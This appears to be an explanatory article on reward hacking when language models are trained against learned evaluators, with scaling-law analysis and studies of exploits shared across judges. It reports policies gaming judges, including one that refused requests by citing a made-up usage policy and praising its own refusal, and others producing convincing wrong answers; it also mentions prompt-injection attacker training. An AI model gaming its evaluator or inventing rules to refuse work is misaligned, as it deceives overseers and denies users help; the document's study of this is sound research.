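# Evaluator-model arms races: does training against a learned evaluator produce real robustness?

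## What it means to train a model against a learned evaluator

After a large language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For some tasks, the score can come from ground truth, a check of correctness that doesn't depend on a trained model, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Most tasks, such as writing maintainable code or a well-argued essay, have no such check. People are often too slow to do the scoring themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a Google DeepMind blog post (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026), points out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word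 fragments that language models read and write. Developers therefore use a second trained model to score the responses.

The model being trained is the policy, which maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The second model is a learned evaluator, meaning any trained model whose output is used to score, reward or attack another model. An evaluator can grade far more responses than human staff could. It also makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that the evaluator scores highly by mistake.

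### The training loop

In a common version of the loop, the policy generates several responses to one prompt and the evaluator scores each one. The algorithm then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps, each time with new responses from the updated policy.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, shows how the evaluator's scores drive each training step. Moving a little probability from response B to response A changes the expected score by A's score minus B's, per unit of probability moved. The quality of the responses therefore affects training only as far as the scores reflect it. If a wrong answer scores 0.9 and a right one 0.6, the update shifts probability toward the wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in the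 Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, calls the difference between an output's true value and its score the proxy gap. Reward hacking is training that exploits this gap, so that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Many developers add a brake. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy:

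quantity to maximise = average score − β × KL divergence

Researchers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between each response's natural log probability under that policy and under the starting policy. A divergence of zero nats means the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, a typical response from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

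The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting model, so that it is less likely to produce outputs unlike the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is less reliable. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. As Wang and colleagues note, a policy can adopt a flattering tone while increasing KL divergence very little. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the penalty out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, because it did not improve performance.

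### Kinds of learned evaluator

The classic evaluator is the reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns a single number, and fit it to those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, a general model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers r to the choices:

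P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that an annotator picks either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scored response to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore predict what an annotator would pick, including any tendency to pick confident or neatly formatted responses.

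A judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare responses, and it may need no extra training. Lambert reproduces the instructions for MT-Bench, a well-known chat test. Its designers told the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, presumably because they expected these to bias its judgments. A judge can also give finer rewards than the marks on its scale. Liu and colleagues had theirs mark from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

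A discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from those of a reference source. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models at Microsoft Research to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that they could observe only through its text. Their discriminator is mathematically a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula and always counts GPT-5-Chat's response as the preferred one. A high score therefore means that a response resembles GPT-5-Chat's, which is a sign of quality only where GPT-5-Chat itself does well.

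In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic writes an argument against the policy's output, and a judge reads both before deciding. The critic's reward goes up by exactly as much as the policy's goes down.

An attacker manipulates what the policy reads. For example, it can use prompt injection, which plants hostile instructions in a web page or file that the policy will open during its task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker of the same name, which earns reward for making defending models fail, while the defenders earn reward for resisting and finishing their original task. The attacker doesn't grade anything, so something else must decide whether an attack worked and whether it was legitimate. OpenAI uses a mix of ordinary programs and language models to filter out illegitimate attacks.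 Training that appears to involve only an attacker and defenders can therefore also rely on a learned judge.

### Fixed, retrained or trained together

Developers can combine evaluator training and policy training in three ways. The simplest is to train the evaluator once, freeze it, and optimise the policy against it. The second is to retrain the evaluator between rounds of policy training. In each round of DynamicRubric, the method from the Tsinghua and Tencent paper, developers first update the evaluator on the current policy's responses while holding the policy fixed, then update the policy while holding the evaluator fixed. Tencent uses a model trained with this method in WeChat Search, where it serves tens of millions of requests a day. The third is to train both simultaneously, as Chi and colleagues do by updating the student and the discriminator on every batch of data. Training is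 called self-play when the two sides have opposing roles and both are updated. Sometimes one model plays both roles under different prompts.

When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator before training the student against it, the student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. They saw no such growth over thousands of steps when they updated the two models simultaneously.

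Real systems often mix the arrangements. In debate training, the critic changes along with the policy, but the judge stays fixed. In DynamicRubric, one model writes yes-or-no criteria for each set of responses and another applies them, but only the first learns. Calling such an evaluator "co-evolving" is accurate but incomplete, because the frozen part keeps the same errors throughout training.

### How a pass rate can rise while accuracy falls

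Suppose a fixed judge grades answers to mathematics problems, passing 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The policy starts out right 60% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 54 of the 60 right ones pass and 8 of the 40 wrong ones pass, for a pass rate of 62%.

Suppose we now train the policy on the judge's verdicts, and it finds a style of wrong answer, perhaps one with a confident closing "verification", that this judge passes 95% of the time. After training, the policy is right only 50% of the time, and all its wrong answers use the new style. Out of 100 answers, 45 of the 50 right ones and 47.5 of the 50 wrong ones pass on average, so the pass rate is 92.5%.

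| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 20% | 95% |
| Pass rate | 62% | 92.5% |
| Passed answers that are right | 87% | 49% |

The pass rate alone would show a gain of about thirty points. The judge has not changed and treats right answers exactly as before, but it now receives a different mix of wrong answers. It passes 95% of wrong answers that use the exploit and only 90% of right answers, so the exploiting policy outscores a perfectly accurate one. Further training would therefore keep replacing right answers with wrong ones.

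A weaker exploit can also do harm. If the new style had passed 85% of the time, turning an ordinary wrong answer into a stylish wrong one would still have raised its pass rate by 65 points, nearly as much as the 70 points from turning it into a right one. Which change the model learns would then depend largely on which is easier to find, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

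Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern in practice when they trained a policy on competition-style mathematics against a fixed judge with no critic. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. To track this, they measured how well the judge's verdicts of right or wrong agreed with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the example above, the coefficient falls from about 0.71 to −0.09. The judge ends up slightly worse than chance because it now passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

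### Real improvement and two kinds of exploit

A policy's score can rise for three reasons. The policy may have improved. It may have learned an evaluator-specific exploit, which is an output that one evaluator overrates but independent evaluators do not. Or it may have learned a shared exploit, which many evaluators overrate because they make the same mistake.

| Outcome | Score from the training evaluator | Scores from independent evaluators | Ground truth |
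|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rises | rise | improves |
| Evaluator-specific exploit | rises | stall or fall | stalls or falls |
| Shared exploit | rises | rise | stalls or falls |

Scoring a model's outputs with a second evaluator exposes exploits that work only on the evaluator used in training. If an exploit works on both evaluators, it raises both scores, just as real improvement would. Only a ground-truth measure of quality can then distinguish the exploit from real improvement, and most tasks don't have one.

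Liu and colleagues produced both kinds of exploit in one set of experiments. They used the large open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, a stronger evaluator that stands in for ground truth, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. Some judges gave a mark immediately, and policies trained against them earned ever higher marks from their own judge but eventually lower ones from the gold evaluator. Other judges reasoned before marking, and policies trained against them earned very high marks from the gold evaluator too, but they did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The researchers found this by reading the outputs, since the scores alone indicated success. The same trick also earned high marks from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had played no part in the training.

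### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about what happens to these outcomes as training gets stronger. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that hard optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Their candidate for that safeguard is the critic. In every set-up they tried at DeepMind, a policy that trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. Those experiments covered only mathematics problems and weak judges, so the claim about any source of reward is still a conjecture. Lambert makes a stronger claim, calling over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward comes from a learned model.

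OpenAI is more hopeful about races in which both sides adapt. As defenders become more robust, the attacker has to find new attacks, which give the next defenders harder training material. *GPT-Red* (Wallace et al., 2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, describes this as the start of a "flywheel for safety" but acknowledges that robustness "remains far from solved". Attack and defence may be a favourable case, though, because whether an agent has sent a password to an outside address is much closer to a matter of fact than whether an essay persuades.

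In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator can instead adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. They still recommend evaluators that change during training, to counter the drift that defeats fixed ones, provided the loop includes either real adversarial competition or outside labels, meaning judgments that come from neither the policy nor the evaluator being trained.

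Much of the dispute is about whether training models against each other can, by itself, teach them which responses are better. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a policy against a writer of grading criteria, reports that this can provide a useful learning signal "even without external supervision", with gains over fixed criteria on several benchmarks. The DynamicRubric paper gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Part of its evaluator's reward is for criteria that some of the current responses pass and others fail. That reward would be the same if every verdict were reversed, so it can teach the evaluator to distinguish between responses but not to tell which are better. For that, the method relies on responses with a known ranking. Attack-and-defence training has a similar limit when a language model judges whether an attack succeeded, because the training can then correct only the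 failures that the judge recognises.

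## How much optimisation a fixed evaluator can support

A frozen evaluator is the easiest case to analyse, because only the policy changes. Much of the research uses best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. The model's weights stay the same, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

### Why score and quality part company

Part of the trouble comes from selecting the response with the highest score. Suppose each score is a response's true quality plus a random error. The top scorer out of n responses probably has both high quality and a positive error, so its score tends to overstate its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

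*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much a score overestimates quality when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If their variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. Stronger selection might find a response that scores 6 points above average, with an expected quality 3 points above average. With this kind of error, stronger selection increases the overestimate, here from 2 points to 3, but quality still improves.

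Distribution shift can make the reward model's errors worse, because the model usually learned from comparisons of the starting policy's responses, and training moves the policy away from those responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer helps.

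Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will make errors, and training reduces them most on the responses in its data. The most accurate reward model for the starting policy's responses is generally not the most accurate one for the trained policy's. In a toy problem, a very small reward model quickly lost accuracy on the policy's current outputs as training changed the policy, and true reward rose and then declined.

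Ackermann and colleagues also tried correcting for the shift when training language models. They retrained the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to write. In one set of summarisation runs, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. But they had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%. Reweighting therefore added only about 4 points of the 12-point gain.

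### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to carefully measure how quality changes with optimisation. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

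The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β how quickly they erode, and both take different values for the two methods. Logarithms are natural throughout. The peak of each curve is where its slope reaches zero:

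| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | twice the peak d | 2.7 times the peak d |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. If a better reward model halved β, the peak gain would double, but reaching it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. In practice, best-of-n may never reach the peak if the reward model is good enough. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, so it can still go past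 the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to distribution shift. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits the idea that they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. Reward models of every size stayed close to chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide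 to a safe limit for the other.

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses. When GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about as well as a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

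### A limit set by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule for the best achievable gain. Their model has five ingredients:

- There is a large pool of possible responses. The true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
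- A prompt makes each response in the pool a possible answer with probability p.
- The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses. Someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing the responses' quality or which prompt will come up.
- The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its average is μ.
- The optimised policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed K.

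Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy, and no way of fitting a reward model to the comparisons, can beat this limit:

average gain over μ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways, and the smaller bound applies. One concerns divergence. A policy can raise its average quality only by shifting probability towards responses that are better than usual, and in a normal distribution very good responses are rare. A standard inequality turns this into a limit for every positive number t:

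gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why the early gains in the 2022 experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL.

The other bound depends on the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about the rest, so a response chosen from outside the data has average quality μ. At best, the policy picks the best response in the data that answers the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses to analyse best-of-n. Counting a response from outside the data as one extra candidate gives the term log(1 + 2pM).

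The limit in this second argument would be the same even if the comparisons revealed the exact quality of every response they included. Cleaner labels can therefore help a policy get closer to the limit, but they can't raise it.

With σ and p both set to 1, the cap grows very slowly:

| Comparisons (M) | Cap on the gain | KL at which data become the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
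| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds less than half a standard deviation and justifies only 2.3 more nats of divergence. If only 1% of the pool is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01), 100,000 comparisons have the same cap as 1,000 comparisons with p = 1.

Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a fixed set of responses gets within a constant factor of the cap. The comparisons give a full ranking if the labels are correct. With 100,000 comparisons, the set can contain 447 responses. The best of 447 normal draws is about 3.0σ above the mean, compared with the cap of 4.9σ.

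### The test with a 70B gold evaluator

Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models follow this pattern, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A fixed language model then wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection achieved at any n. They repeated the analysis with a method that gives more weight to high-scoring responses instead of always taking the top one.

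The peak gain grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation across training sets, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold evaluator's true preference, √log M still explained about 95%. The evidence against √M and M is strong, but the choice between √log M and log M is less clear. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and fitted slightly better than √log M with noisy ones. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

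These fits had a free intercept and slope, so they test the shape of the curve but not specific values such as 4.9σ. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies could only help by generalising from other prompts. The theory represents that ability by p, and there is no obvious way to measure p in a real reward model. The gold scores were also not normally distributed, and the experiment selected among existing responses without training a policy.

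### When quality actually falls

Even if the gain is capped, quality may level off rather than fall. Whether it falls depends on the evaluator's errors, especially among the highest-scoring responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no real gain by occasionally producing wildly overrated responses.

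Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the score | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all responses | keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, where large errors are somewhat more common | rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, where extreme errors are much more common | rises, then returns to the starting average |
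| Normal, but with the widest spread for bad responses | can fall below the starting average |

The last case is the most worrying because the evaluator can look good in ordinary tests. When errors are largest for bad responses, those responses get the most extreme scores, and best-of-n selects the highest. In one simulation, quality fell even though the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Ordinary accuracy is measured across all responses, so it can hide errors in the top 1% of scores, where best-of-64 gets its answer nearly half the time.

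Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of real reward models and tasks. In six, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. All six involved writing code, and none involved the other four tasks. Using one reward model, Starling-7B, to choose the best of 32 responses lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. However, choosing from 32 samples corresponds to only 2.5 nats, so the study would have missed failures that appear only under stronger optimisation.

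If quality does turn down, developers want to know whether the first peak is the highest. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which quality changes direction at most once. Gui and colleagues are more cautious, guaranteeing a single peak only if average quality, plotted against score rank, itself has a single peak. Finding the peak also takes labelled examples of true quality, which are often scarce.

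*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does derive a decline, because it assumes a different starting point. In the model from Aouad and colleagues, the starting policy is no better than a random choice from the pool, so a response chosen because of an error is no worse on average than the policy's usual response. Marklund and colleagues assume that ordinary behaviour is much better than most of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about. An agent that optimises the wrong reward hard enough will then usually do worse than one that knows nothing. They prove that preventing this can require an impractical amount of information about the true reward, although milder optimisation can still help. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which makes the reward harder to learn than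 it is in practice. But their starting point seems closer than the one in Aouad and colleagues' model to reinforcement learning on a language model, which already writes sensible text and could move towards any string of words.

The cap also assumes that all the comparisons are chosen in advance. If each result could decide the next pairing, as in a knockout tournament, 100,000 error-free comparisons would identify the best of 100,001 responses, a gain of about 4.4σ. That is much closer to the cap than the 3.0σ from comparing every pair. Retraining an evaluator on the updated policy's responses also changes which responses are compared, and these may be better on average than anything the starting policy usually writes. The model draws every response from one fixed distribution, so its cap applies to an evaluator trained once. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future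 work.

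## Exploits that fool one evaluator and exploits that fool many

When training against a fixed evaluator lowers quality, the policy has learned to exploit a mistake the evaluator makes. Adding a second evaluator helps less if it makes the same mistake. In two 2026 studies, policies trained against language-model judges learned exploits that also fooled judges not used in training.

### A refusal that earned high marks

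Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that score immediately. Their judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 scores from the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges also learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold evaluator scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

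Every policy trained against a judge that marked immediately ended in the familiar kind of reward hacking. With larger judges, gold marks peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

In training against the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The Llama policy had learned the refusal trick. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it cited a made-up rule against 350-word texts. It also printed a line announcing the end of the response, then praised the refusal after that line. The researchers read 100 outputs and found the same pattern in all of them.

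The gold evaluator already had instructions to give very poor marks to anything crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to describe this specific trick, but the trick still worked. In its reasoning about the essay, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the refusal was correct and gave it the top mark of 9.

They then tried the policy on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The judge, prompts and form of grading differed from those used in training. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical and use a different baseline, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, used a related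 trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

Neither Qwen policy reached this level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. Newer judges may also be harder to fool than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

### Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

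| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, marks immediately, uses written criteria | 89.7 | gold marks fall |
| 8B, reasons, trained on gold reasoning | 89.3 | gold marks keep rising |
| 14B, marks immediately | 87.8 | gold marks fall |
| 4B, reasons, trained on gold reasoning | 85.9 | gold marks keep rising |
| 4B, reasons, trained on gold marks only | 85.1 | gold marks fall |

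The judge with the highest agreement was still hacked, and the two 4B judges led to opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point. Only one of the two had access to the gold evaluator's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such detailed supervision makes a better judge. Given what the Llama policy learned, another possible explanation is that the judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning copied the flaws in that reasoning, so outputs that fooled the judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured quality by the gold evaluator's scores.

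Agreement on a fixed set also leaves out the policy. A judge's flaw does no harm in training unless the policy sometimes produces the response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the starting policy writes a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Their patterns were empty answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The starting policy almost never wrote these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited its judge, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first, but in only six of those runs was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often.

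A judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately can still be easier to exploit. A fine-tuned version of one judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Exposure might also explain why only the Llama policy mastered the refusal, though Liu and colleagues don't report how often each starting policy wrote anything like it.

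Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, however, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply by the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. A more accurate judge may therefore limit the damage on average, though its accuracy doesn't reveal which specific flaws a policy could exploit.

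### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The gold evaluator in the refusal experiment could itself be fooled. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, avoided this by using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The answer key was a "hidden anchor" that neither the policy nor any judge saw.

Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then judged its own answers. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the whole cycle ran twice. Zhou calls this self-play, although the judge was never trained to catch the model's errors. The model also had to answer in a short format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low.

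On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's overestimate barely changed, so the judge's rewards had caused the inflation. A frozen copy of the original judge also passed more of the new wrong answers, so the answers had changed, not just the judge's standard. These wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic.

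If a is accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that pass and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy, because a judge can only overrate wrong answers. With a at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.80, and the gap reached 0.735. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap was only 0.086. Much of the 0.735 gap therefore came from not letting the policy reason first. Chance also mattered, since only three of five runs showed the inflation when a Gemma model was both policy and judge.

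Zhou then gave the Qwen policy's answers to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The Llama judge's pass rate for wrong answers rose only slightly, but it also started rejecting more right answers, so the gap between its pass rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 27 points to 8. The last row shows a strict panel that passes an answer only if all three judges do. It passed 55% of wrong answers after training in the mildest of three runs, and the average was 65%. Much of that weakness existed before training, when the panel passed 44% of wrong answers. But training also created new failures. Of the 255 wrong answers that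 newly passed all three judges, 117 replaced answers that all three had rejected.

Training against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy didn't improve.

### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

One reason evaluators share errors is that language models learn from overlapping text, and developers often build one model on another or train it on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors, so replacing a panel's weak evaluators with strong ones can make the panel's errors more alike.

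The task is another reason exploits transfer between judges. A judge with no answer key has to go by how right an answer looks, and Zhou argues that this makes different judges respond to the same signal. Tidy steps and a confident conclusion look right to both a Llama model and a Gemma model, so a policy that learns to produce them for one judge also scores well with the others.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlapped. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.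 Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even when the weights were based on the correct answers. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama and Qwen models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge was so strict that it rejected answers to which it assigned a 96% probability of being correct, including Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic. The Llama model correctly named the capital of a former state on 12 of the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. When tested on new questions after training,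 the model declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Training against a majority vote of five judges did nearly as much harm. The two models stopped giving 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, because the judges shared a tendency to reject these answers.

A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to pass the wrong answers of the model trained against it. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had mostly memorised those wrong answers one question at a time. A judge's preference for a form of answer, such as a long one, did carry over. An evaluator's errors seem to matter most when they depend on a feature that the policy can recognise or reproduce in any response.

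### Three judges with and without shared errors

Suppose a panel of three judges accepts an answer only if all three pass it, and each judge passes 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong answers.

Now suppose 100 of those 1,000 wrong answers look especially convincing, and each judge passes 90% of them. If each judge still passes 20% of all the wrong answers, it must pass 110 of the other 900, or about 12%. Within each group, the judges still err independently.

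| | Independent errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers each judge passes | 200 | 200 |
| Convincing ones that pass all three | no such group | 73 |
| Others that pass all three | 8 | 2 |
| Total that pass the panel | 8 | 75 |

Each judge is individually no worse, but the panel lets through about nine times as many errors. The correlation between any two judges in the second column is 0.34, slightly below what Kohli measured. These figures are for a policy that hasn't been trained yet. If training leads it to write only the convincing kind of wrong answer, the panel will pass 73% of them.

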